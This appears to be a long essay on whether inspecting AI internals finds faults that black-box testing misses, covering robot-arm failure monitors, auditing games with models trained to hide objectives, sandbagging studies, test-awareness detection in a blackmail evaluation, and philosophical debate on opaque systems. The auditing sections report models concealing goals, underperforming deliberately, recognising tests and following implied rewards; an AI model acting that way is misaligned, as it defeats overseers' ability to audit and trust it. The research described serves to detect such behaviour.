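A person outside the robot can also notice a failure. Ahmed and colleagues tested the simplest external alarm, which goes off when an attempt takes longer than 95% of successful ones. On π0.5, it typically went off 158 steps after the failure began, much later than the internal monitor. They didn't compare MIND with a system that watches the arm on video, which would be a harder test.

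Looking inside should have its clearest advantage in explaining a failure. Suppose the gripper closes short of the bowl. If the feature "gripper closing next" turns on while the feature "gripper near the bowl" stays off, MIND reports a decision to close too early. If the error had been about where the bowl was, the policy might have represented the gripper as near the bowl when it wasn't, and both features would have been on.

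In one failed attempt to move a black bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper made up 30% of the evidence for the alarm, and no feature for a grasped bowl had ever come on. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are normally always on but were off, which is hard to turn into a repair. A language model turned this record into a note, writing that the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times".

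These notes are still poor at identifying the type of failure. On OpenVLA, 15 of 48 answers were correct, while a simple mechanical rule got 16 right from the same record, so a better language model probably wouldn't help much. Ahmed and colleagues think their list of concepts leaves out the task stages that would distinguish one failure from another.

The early grasp example also depends on a feature being inactive, and a feature may stay inactive even when the event it tracks occurs. Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 movements by steering OpenVLA, but closing the gripper was not among them, so the feature may accompany the decision without causing it. An engineer could check by repeating the failed attempt while holding the "gripper closing next" feature at zero until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the arm then picked up the bowl, the early decision would be a much better explanation of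 the failure. On π0.5, the engineer would first have to look for a different feature, because the directions that predict gripper closing in that model push against it.

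## Do investigators who can look inside find faults that testers miss?

Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their monitor with outside testing of the same robot. To find out whether inspection reveals more than testing, researchers must give investigators the same faulty system but different kinds of access to it. The best experiments of this kind use language models rather than robots. An investigator can question a language model thousands of times without resetting any physical objects. A language model can also answer questions about itself, which a robot arm that outputs only movements can't do. Both differences favour testing. But engineers build VLAs from the same kind of network, and researchers inspect both with probes and sparse autoencoders.

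Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send a system inputs and read its outputs. With the weights and activations, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that make the system fail, interpret its workings, and retrain a copy to see what else it can do. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data and the developer's documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. Later experiments have tested parts of this dispute.

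### Chocolate in the omelette

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known test of this question in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training, and its grades can be based on the wrong criteria.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. In the first, the model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it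 was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. The data may have mattered more than the weights, which weakens the result as evidence for inspection. Someone who notices the model's odd fondness for chocolate can search the training documents for an explanation and find the invented paper.

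Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. So the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

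Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but produces a paragraph of English instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards both for getting close to the original. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and then read activation descriptions that referred to this as a known bias of reward models. Agents could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help them.

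This is the best evidence in these studies that inspection can reveal a cause that testers would struggle to find, but it has weaknesses. The researchers trained the instrument on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an instrument trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't have known which layer to choose. Agents also didn't find significantly more separate biases with the instrument. When they could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and reading activations didn't help them further.

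### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing one model can't show which kind of access works best in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

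The investigator was an AI agent that could always converse with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
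| Many prompts that force the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts so the agent doesn't have to. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques gave it no advantage over ordinary conversation.

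The five tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Extra information can mislead an investigator. For instance, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

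Inspection tools helped the agent find some faults but not others. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when somebody brought up specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. It found the behaviour in 14 attempts with a tool that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with either of two tools that only send prompts. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. No inspection tool helped the agent find it, but when the model had to write the user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

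The agents did not follow up on some of the evidence from inspection. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the features, so these results depend on both the tool and its user.

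These tools also transfer poorly to robots. The three most successful all work by getting a model to produce revealing text. A robot arm has no text to continue, and someone testing it from outside can only vary the scene and the instruction.

How well a model hides its fault also matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and accused neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

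### When asking is as good as looking

An investigator has little need for tools such as autoencoders if a model truthfully explains its own answers. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by deciding in advance whether their models would explain themselves truthfully. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten facts it received. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third a false reason, and the rest no reason.

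An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the other 90. In most conditions, it also had one extra source of information. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points:

| Extra information | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
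| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching works backwards through the network from the answer to estimate how much each fact contributed to it. It was the best of the inspection methods, and most of the others added nothing. Asking the model worked slightly better than relevance patching when the model was truthful, but made results worse when it wasn't. Relevance patching did about equally well with all three sorts of model, which is an advantage because an auditor usually doesn't know which sort is answering.

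However, Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that looked for decision rules consistent with the ten examples. It got 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% right without looking inside the models or asking for reasons. The program had been told what form the rule took, much like Moore's tester, who could identify a machine after learning how many states it had. With that knowledge and ten examples, it did nearly as well as the best inspection method.

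Inspection improved diagnosis more than prediction. When the models gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but predictions improved by less than five points. The investigator often knew which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds.

The way researchers plant a fault can distort such comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the original training had damaged the general abilities of Zhong and colleagues' models, and retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. Those whose general abilities recovered most tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, which translates an activation into likely output words. *Pando* may therefore underrate that tool. But training a model narrowly to have one odd behaviour can also leave obvious traces in its activations, which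 would make inspection look better than it is.

### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided both problems by studying mistakes that models make anyway. For example, the language model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function for random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. An AI investigator suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were causing the error, so it renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

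This is a convincing diagnosis from outside the model, and a complete investigation costs about one or two dollars. The diagnosis identifies which input feature caused the mistake, but not what the network did with that feature.

Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such experiments to evaluate inspection. A second AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would affect the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

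Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The most convincing results on robot arms came from altering activations, so this negative result doesn't weaken them.

Inspection has also helped explain a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its activations and found references to Russian before the first obvious cue in the message, the word "vodka". They suspected faulty training examples, looked for them, and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers.

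Karvonen and colleagues object that a language model could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. That is a good reason to doubt that inspection was necessary. It may still have been useful for helping an engineer decide which of several plausible guesses to check first.

### Exams that the system recognises

All these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists this as a strength of black-box audits and calls their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. The guarantee fails if the system can distinguish a test from use.

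Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks in ordinary use, but recognises 99% of tests and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000. The chance that it gets through 3,000 tests without a failure is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

A tester who sees this perfect run and applies the zero-failure rule will conclude with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. The true rate is ten times that limit, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the estimate. The same kind of error can arise without any intent to deceive, as it did with the robot arms that did well on LIBERO's familiar scenes but failed when someone moved the camera.

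Language models can recognise when they are being tested. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' instrument produced this description of its activations: "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

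They applied the instrument to 16 sets of tests. In ten of them, it flagged more than 5% of conversations for signs that the model suspected a test, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that suspicion down. For comparison, it flagged two conversations (4%) from ordinary programming work, and both turned out to be about designing tests.

Nobody can check these readings against what the model represents, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them the same. Steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered the readings accordingly. The percentages themselves mean little, though. In the blackmail test, the instrument detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the instrument sampled only 50 words or word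 fragments from each long response.

Anthropic now inspects its models for such faults before releasing them. Karvonen and colleagues note that its system cards, the safety reports published with new models, describe using inspection tools to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) could tell they were being tested without saying so. These uses mostly come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. During the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, inspection suggested that the model had broken a rule and was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded its work, though none of this appeared in what it wrote.

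A model's behaviour can also depend on what its instructions reveal about grading. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code implying that even numbers would be rewarded, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

A tester can find this effect without access to the model's internals by comparing its answers with and without the extra line. Inspection added evidence about the cause. The researchers took the instrument's descriptions of the model's activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. The researchers caution that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle.

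Ordinary use can reveal faults that neither investigators nor testers were looking for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks. Their use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, and later restored limited access.

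### What the sceptics say

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has been an influential critic of relying on interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current research, on interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability. He also complains that people hold black-box methods to a standard of rigour that they don't apply to inspection.

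A reader commenting on the post went further, pointing out that a developer may also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, or to use a model safely despite knowing that it is. The reader doubted that inspection would help much with either. The doubt about convincing others seems right for now, since a regulator would probably find a recording of a model sabotaging its work more persuasive than a list of features.

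Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful in an essay published shortly before Nanda's post. He writes that developers can find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only in practice. Looking inside, he writes, might let them block all jailbreaks systematically, but none of the experiments above comes close to that.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that years of effort to explain networks through their internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and that the effort rests on a mistaken assumption. They point out that Google DeepMind had decided to work less on sparse autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite position, though not as a direct reply, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic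 Interpretability*. They hold that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a network.

Inspection provided a clue that led to a batch of faulty Russian training examples, so the claim that it has provided no insight is now too strong. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer that such a clue does not come close to explaining how the model works.

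Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now works on problems where it can measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

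A commenter on the team's proposal replied that researchers can seldom say in advance what a major breakthrough will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its applications. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if inspection has to beat black-box methods on every task, only research that passes that test will survive, even if it produces no understanding.

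That is a real danger when researchers measure only prediction. But dropping the comparison would be worse, because researchers could then credit looking inside for gains that came from better questioning. Zhong and colleagues kept the comparison and separately scored whether the investigator had named the facts behind a decision. Relevance patching made the most difference on that score.

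## Is a good record enough if nobody understands the system?

A cancer patient may not care whether anyone can explain a surgeon's decisions, as long as the operation works. The Chilean essay *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* quotes a thought experiment about this that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, tweeted on February 20, 2020. The patient must choose between a black-box AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

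His argument assumes that patients should choose the surgeon more likely to cure them, and that cure rates show which surgeon that is. If both premises are true, the patient should choose the AI even though nobody understands it.

The argument that a good record is enough works well for a robot arm that moves bowls. If one arm drops one bowl in ten and another drops one in five, and all the bowls cost the same, a factory should buy the more reliable arm. But patients differ from one another more than bowls do, and they care which of them the surgeon fails to cure.

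### Ninety per cent of whom?

The Chilean essay "A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox" (title translated) includes a graph of the preference for a human or a robot doctor against the complexity of the cancer and how typical the patient is. Suppose 90% of patients are typical, and the AI cures 95% of them but only 45% of the others. Its overall cure rate is 90%. If a human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, an unusual patient who relies on the averages will choose the AI, although the human is more likely to cure them.

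Testers can discover this by counting unusual patients separately, but they have to know what is unusual for this system. An unusual case might be a rare tumour or a scan from a different brand of scanner.

Switching to the AI surgeon would leave some patients worse off even if every patient has the same chances. If the two surgeons' failures are unrelated, out of 100 patients the AI cures 18 whom the human would not have cured, and fails to cure 8 whom the human would have. Hinton's patient chooses to take that risk, but a pedestrian never agreed to a driverless car's software. Pedestrians as a group still gain if the cars hit fewer of them. That seems a good reason to allow the cars if everyone shares the risk about equally, but a much weaker one if the failures mainly harm, say, people in wheelchairs.

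Robbins (2019) gives a real example of uneven failure in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. Software that classifies moles as malignant or harmless outperforms dermatologists but does poorly on dark skin. Robbins points out that the software doesn't use skin colour as a reason for its verdicts, so explaining one verdict would not expose the problem, but testing each group separately would.

### Aspirin and opaque machines

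The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque systems by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of use nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses London's argument, which runs roughly like this:

- Doctors are right to use a treatment that nobody can explain if careful trials show that it works.
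- Opaque AI systems are like such treatments in the ways that matter.
- Doctors are therefore right to use an opaque AI system if careful trials show that it works.

London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. For a long time, surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

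Buijsman objects that a treatment doesn't decide anything. A doctor can give a reason for prescribing aspirin, such as the results of a trial, whereas a system that makes diagnoses takes over the part of the job that calls for reasons. This objection seems weaker for a robot arm, whose owner can also cite trials as the reason for using it. A more serious difference is that aspirin stays the same, so a trial from decades ago still applies to today's tablets, while a maker may change a robot's software every few weeks.

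### The moon and the traffic light

A record supports a prediction about the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect the system. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, recalls that Tesla's driving software once classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down in the middle of the highway. A record of daytime driving, however long, would not have predicted this. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical AI as a problem partly because it can undermine confidence that a system will work on new cases.

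Using a system can also change the conditions that made it accurate. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have kept these patients out, and more of them would have died. A doctor who could read the model would have noticed that it counted asthma as a good sign. London's side can rightly reply that testers should have tried the model in its intended use, where its advice affects the outcome, but such a test might have found the fault through patients' deaths.

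People who supervise a system also respond to its record. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, because they put in less effort. In another experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually ignored it when it disagreed with them.

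These results matter for a robot with a human supervisor, such as the car in Tempe, because the robot's own success rate doesn't determine how safe the pair will be. Buijsman uses them to argue that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations. He also admits that the explanations engineers can now offer typically fall short of what supervisors need. The experiments therefore show a weakness in relying on accuracy more clearly than they show how to fix it.

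### Reliability as a ground for trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to defend relying on a system's performance. They argue for computational reliabilism, the view that people can justifiably believe a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. On this view, a doctor can trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program is reliable.

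A high success rate is only part of what they mean by reliability. They take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- comparison of the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which shows whether a result is only an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

This makes their position harder to refute with examples from robotics. The arms that failed when someone moved the camera had a good record but poor robustness, so a reliabilist wouldn't have trusted them either. The view is less useful for deciding how much reliability is enough. Durán and Jongsma describe a process that gives trustworthy results "most of the time", which may be fine for a second opinion but not for a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day beside a person.

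They also argue that transparency can't provide the trust its supporters want. Suppose an engineer uses a tool that produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced a network. The engineer has to trust that the heatmap is right. If that requires the tool to be transparent too, the engineer needs another tool to explain it, and so on without end.

Buijsman answers that many explanation tools aren't black boxes, and that some correctly describe at least part of what a system does. A simpler reply is that the regress is a problem only for people who think trust always requires transparency. If reliability is enough to justify trust in a chemotherapy program, it is enough to justify trust in an explanation tool. Engineers can check such a tool by experiment, as Swann and colleagues did by steering a robot arm.

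Durán and Jongsma come closer to requiring transparency than their title suggests. They propose it as an additional indicator of reliability and even call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

They also don't think that a justified belief settles what to do. If a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because of the side effects, even if both accept the warning. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling, but still see reasons for fear, because someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

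### Hitting and dancing

Robbins argues that a decision needs reasons only if it could harm someone, whoever or whatever makes it. He expects an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but "I don't know" is good enough when she suddenly starts to dance. He also argues that machine learning can't supply reasons, so people should use it only for decisions that don't need them and leave the rest to humans or to programs with explicit rules.

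Robbins's examples of suitable uses include software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins considers it harmless because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without it. In a footnote, though, he mentions the worry that operators might stop looking for cases the software hasn't flagged.

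This division is hard to apply to a robot. Closing a gripper is harmless unless someone's finger is in the way, and the same policy produces the movement in both cases. People would have to sort whole jobs instead of single movements, and almost any job near people could cause harm. Taken strictly, Robbins's rule would keep machine learning out of most of a driverless car's decisions, however good the car's safety record. His view therefore gives less support than it first appears to those who defend judging systems by their performance.

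Robbins also thinks that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose. An explanation helps only if somebody can tell good reasons from bad ones, but anyone who knows the good reasons could write them into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it, as they do when they recognise a good driver. The bowl arm supports his reply, because an engineer knows that the arm should close its gripper when the bowl is between the fingers, but can't write a rule that finds a bowl in a camera image.

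### Can an engineer repair what nobody understands?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination. If they can achieve that in other ways, they shouldn't insist on interpretability. For example, an auditor can find discrimination by comparing the results for different groups, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story of the bank.

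She also distinguishes causes from justifications. In a passage that Pedeferri (2021) quotes, she compares a causal account of a network's output to the answer of a person who is asked for a reason and describes how their neurons are firing. This is a good objection for a rejected loan applicant, but not for an engineer who wants to repair the bowl arm. The engineer is looking for a cause, and an account of the arm's artificial neurons might be exactly what they need. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for giving up the concept.

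Her argument works best for repair if engineers can fix faults without finding their causes, and sometimes they can. Further training on varied scenes helped one robot arm cope with a moved camera, though it barely helped with a different starting pose. Engineers can also work around a fault, for example by keeping a robot out of the places where it fails. But without knowing the cause, they can't tell beforehand whether more training will help. Training may also change any part of the network, so they have to retest the old abilities as well as test the new one.

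Krishnan's argument does not apply to diagnosis, because knowing the cause is itself the goal and so can't be bypassed. Experiments from outside the system can supply part of that knowledge, but a success rate can't.

### The readable alternative

Hinton's patient has only two surgeons to choose from. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would ask why there isn't an AI surgeon that people can understand and that also cures 90% of patients. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. An explanation that matches the system 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. For decisions with serious consequences, she recommends using models that people can understand from the start.

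Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-line model predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone can see that it uses age and sex, and can object to that.

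However, those predictions start from a short list of facts about a person, while a robot starts from camera images. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen praise simple models where engineers can build them, but consider such models difficult to use with images or text. The Next Web's article on Rudin's paper (2020) also notes that the trade-off depends on the kind of data. Rudin's advice therefore suits a robot's braking rule better than its recognition of bowls. Engineers can still put a readable step between recognition and the braking rule, as Motional's engineers did with their car's concepts, but the label on that step may be wrong.

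Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) makes the demand more precise by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the machine and data used.

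Engineers can have some of these kinds of transparency without the others. They can read the code of a neural-network arm and record every activation during a failed grasp without knowing what method the network uses to determine when to close the gripper. In Tempe, investigators got run transparency from the recorded labels and functional transparency from the rule about tracking history. They needed both, and could not have got either from a long list of successful trips.

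### Somebody has to answer for it

One argument against relying on performance is that it is fair to blame someone for a decision only if that person could have known and weighed the reasons for it. If nobody can know an opaque system's reasons, it would be unfair to blame anyone for what it decides.

Durán and Jongsma reject this conclusion. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for how they use them. The same applies to a company that uses a robot. Its managers may be unable to explain why the robot hit someone, but they can explain why they chose it, and a good record is an excellent reason.

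How much this matters depends on what people want from responsibility. An owner who agrees to pay for all the damage a robot does can compensate the victim without knowing the cause. But if the owner, the manufacturer and the supplier of the brakes each blame the others, somebody has to find out what failed. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Looking at outcomes could show whether a policy treats people well overall, but not which of the three caused a particular injury.

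Buijsman proposes a compromise in which an opaque system only supports a human, who makes the final decision and can explain it without referring to the system. This could work for a bank or a hospital. A robot that needs tens of commands a second can't wait for a person to approve each one, so people are mostly left to decide which robot to use, where, and for what.

### Nobody can open a surgeon's head

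Defenders of performance have another reply, which is that people don't meet this standard either. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes Hinton's example of a handwritten number, which people and neural networks can both recognise without being able to explain how. John Zerilli and three colleagues turned the comparison into a charge of unfairness in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument, which in slightly simpler words is this:

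- Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
- If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
- It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Some evidence suggests that people do apply a double standard. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

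Hill rejects the argument, and Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends higher standards for algorithms in some situations. Even if the comparison with humans is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it isn't unfair to ask for more transparency where more is possible. Perhaps surgeons should be more transparent too, but nobody knows how to inspect a surgeon's brain in useful detail without harming the surgeon. An engineer can record everything a network computes, repeat the same decision a thousand times and change one number to see what happens.

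Humans are also less opaque in practice than the argument assumes. A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour on the road because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who stops for a red light in the morning will recognise one in the afternoon and won't mistake the moon for a traffic light. This knowledge lets the examiner generalise from a short test without inspecting the driver's brain. Testers know much less about which abilities go together in a neural network, so they need either a far longer record or other evidence about how the network works.

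Another difference is that thousands of robots may run the same software. A human driver's bad habit affects the people that driver meets, while a fault in shared software can show up in every city on the same evening. This makes finding faults early more important, and also more worthwhile, since a single repair can reach the whole fleet.

### One dropped bowl

Suppose the bowl arm has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and then drops one bowl in 2,000 attempts in a factory. That rate is still within the limit that the trials supported. The operator can keep using the record to predict how many bowls will break each month, as long as the work stays the same.

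The record is much less useful to the engineer. The trials included no failures to compare with this one, and the drop rate alone doesn't reveal the cause. The record will be more useful after a repair, as a standard that the new version has to match.

The factory's managers can use the 3,000 trials to show that they acted reasonably in buying the arm. But the trials don't help the bowl's owner find out whether the manufacturer's software or a camera that somebody knocked out of place caused the drop.

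## Should robots be built, and required by law, to be open to inspection?

The owner of the dropped bowl is more likely to learn what went wrong if the maker designed the arm to keep evidence that people can read. Makers of driverless cars disagree about how much of their software should be readable. Waymo builds in intermediate outputs that engineers can check, while Tesla and the British company Wayve argue for a single network with as few hand-made parts as possible. Governments have also begun to write their own requirements.

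### What Waymo's engineers can read

Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but the model also produces descriptions of the scene that people can understand. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three main parts:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and quickly detects objects.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to turn around.
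- The world decoder uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

The parts communicate through embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training, much like the activations in a robot arm's network. The parts are trained together, so a bad path can lead to changes in all three. The model also outputs a readable list of objects, their attributes and elements of the road. Engineers use this list to check the car's paths, run simulations and score its driving.

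Before a Waymo car follows any path, a separate onboard layer checks it. Waymo describes this layer as an AI-based system that blocks any path that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws, or risk a collision.

### "You can't build trust with a black box"

The fourth lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues that a pure end-to-end network, which turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, can fail in ways that are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Neither the post nor the interview gives figures to support that finding.

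Waymo objects that people can't understand how a black box decides, but its solution is a layer that checks the result. Such a layer can stop a bad path without anyone learning why the model proposed it. Like the monitor that Mitsch and colleagues describe, it works just as well when people can't read the model. Waymo's argument therefore supports checking a robot's decisions more than making them readable.

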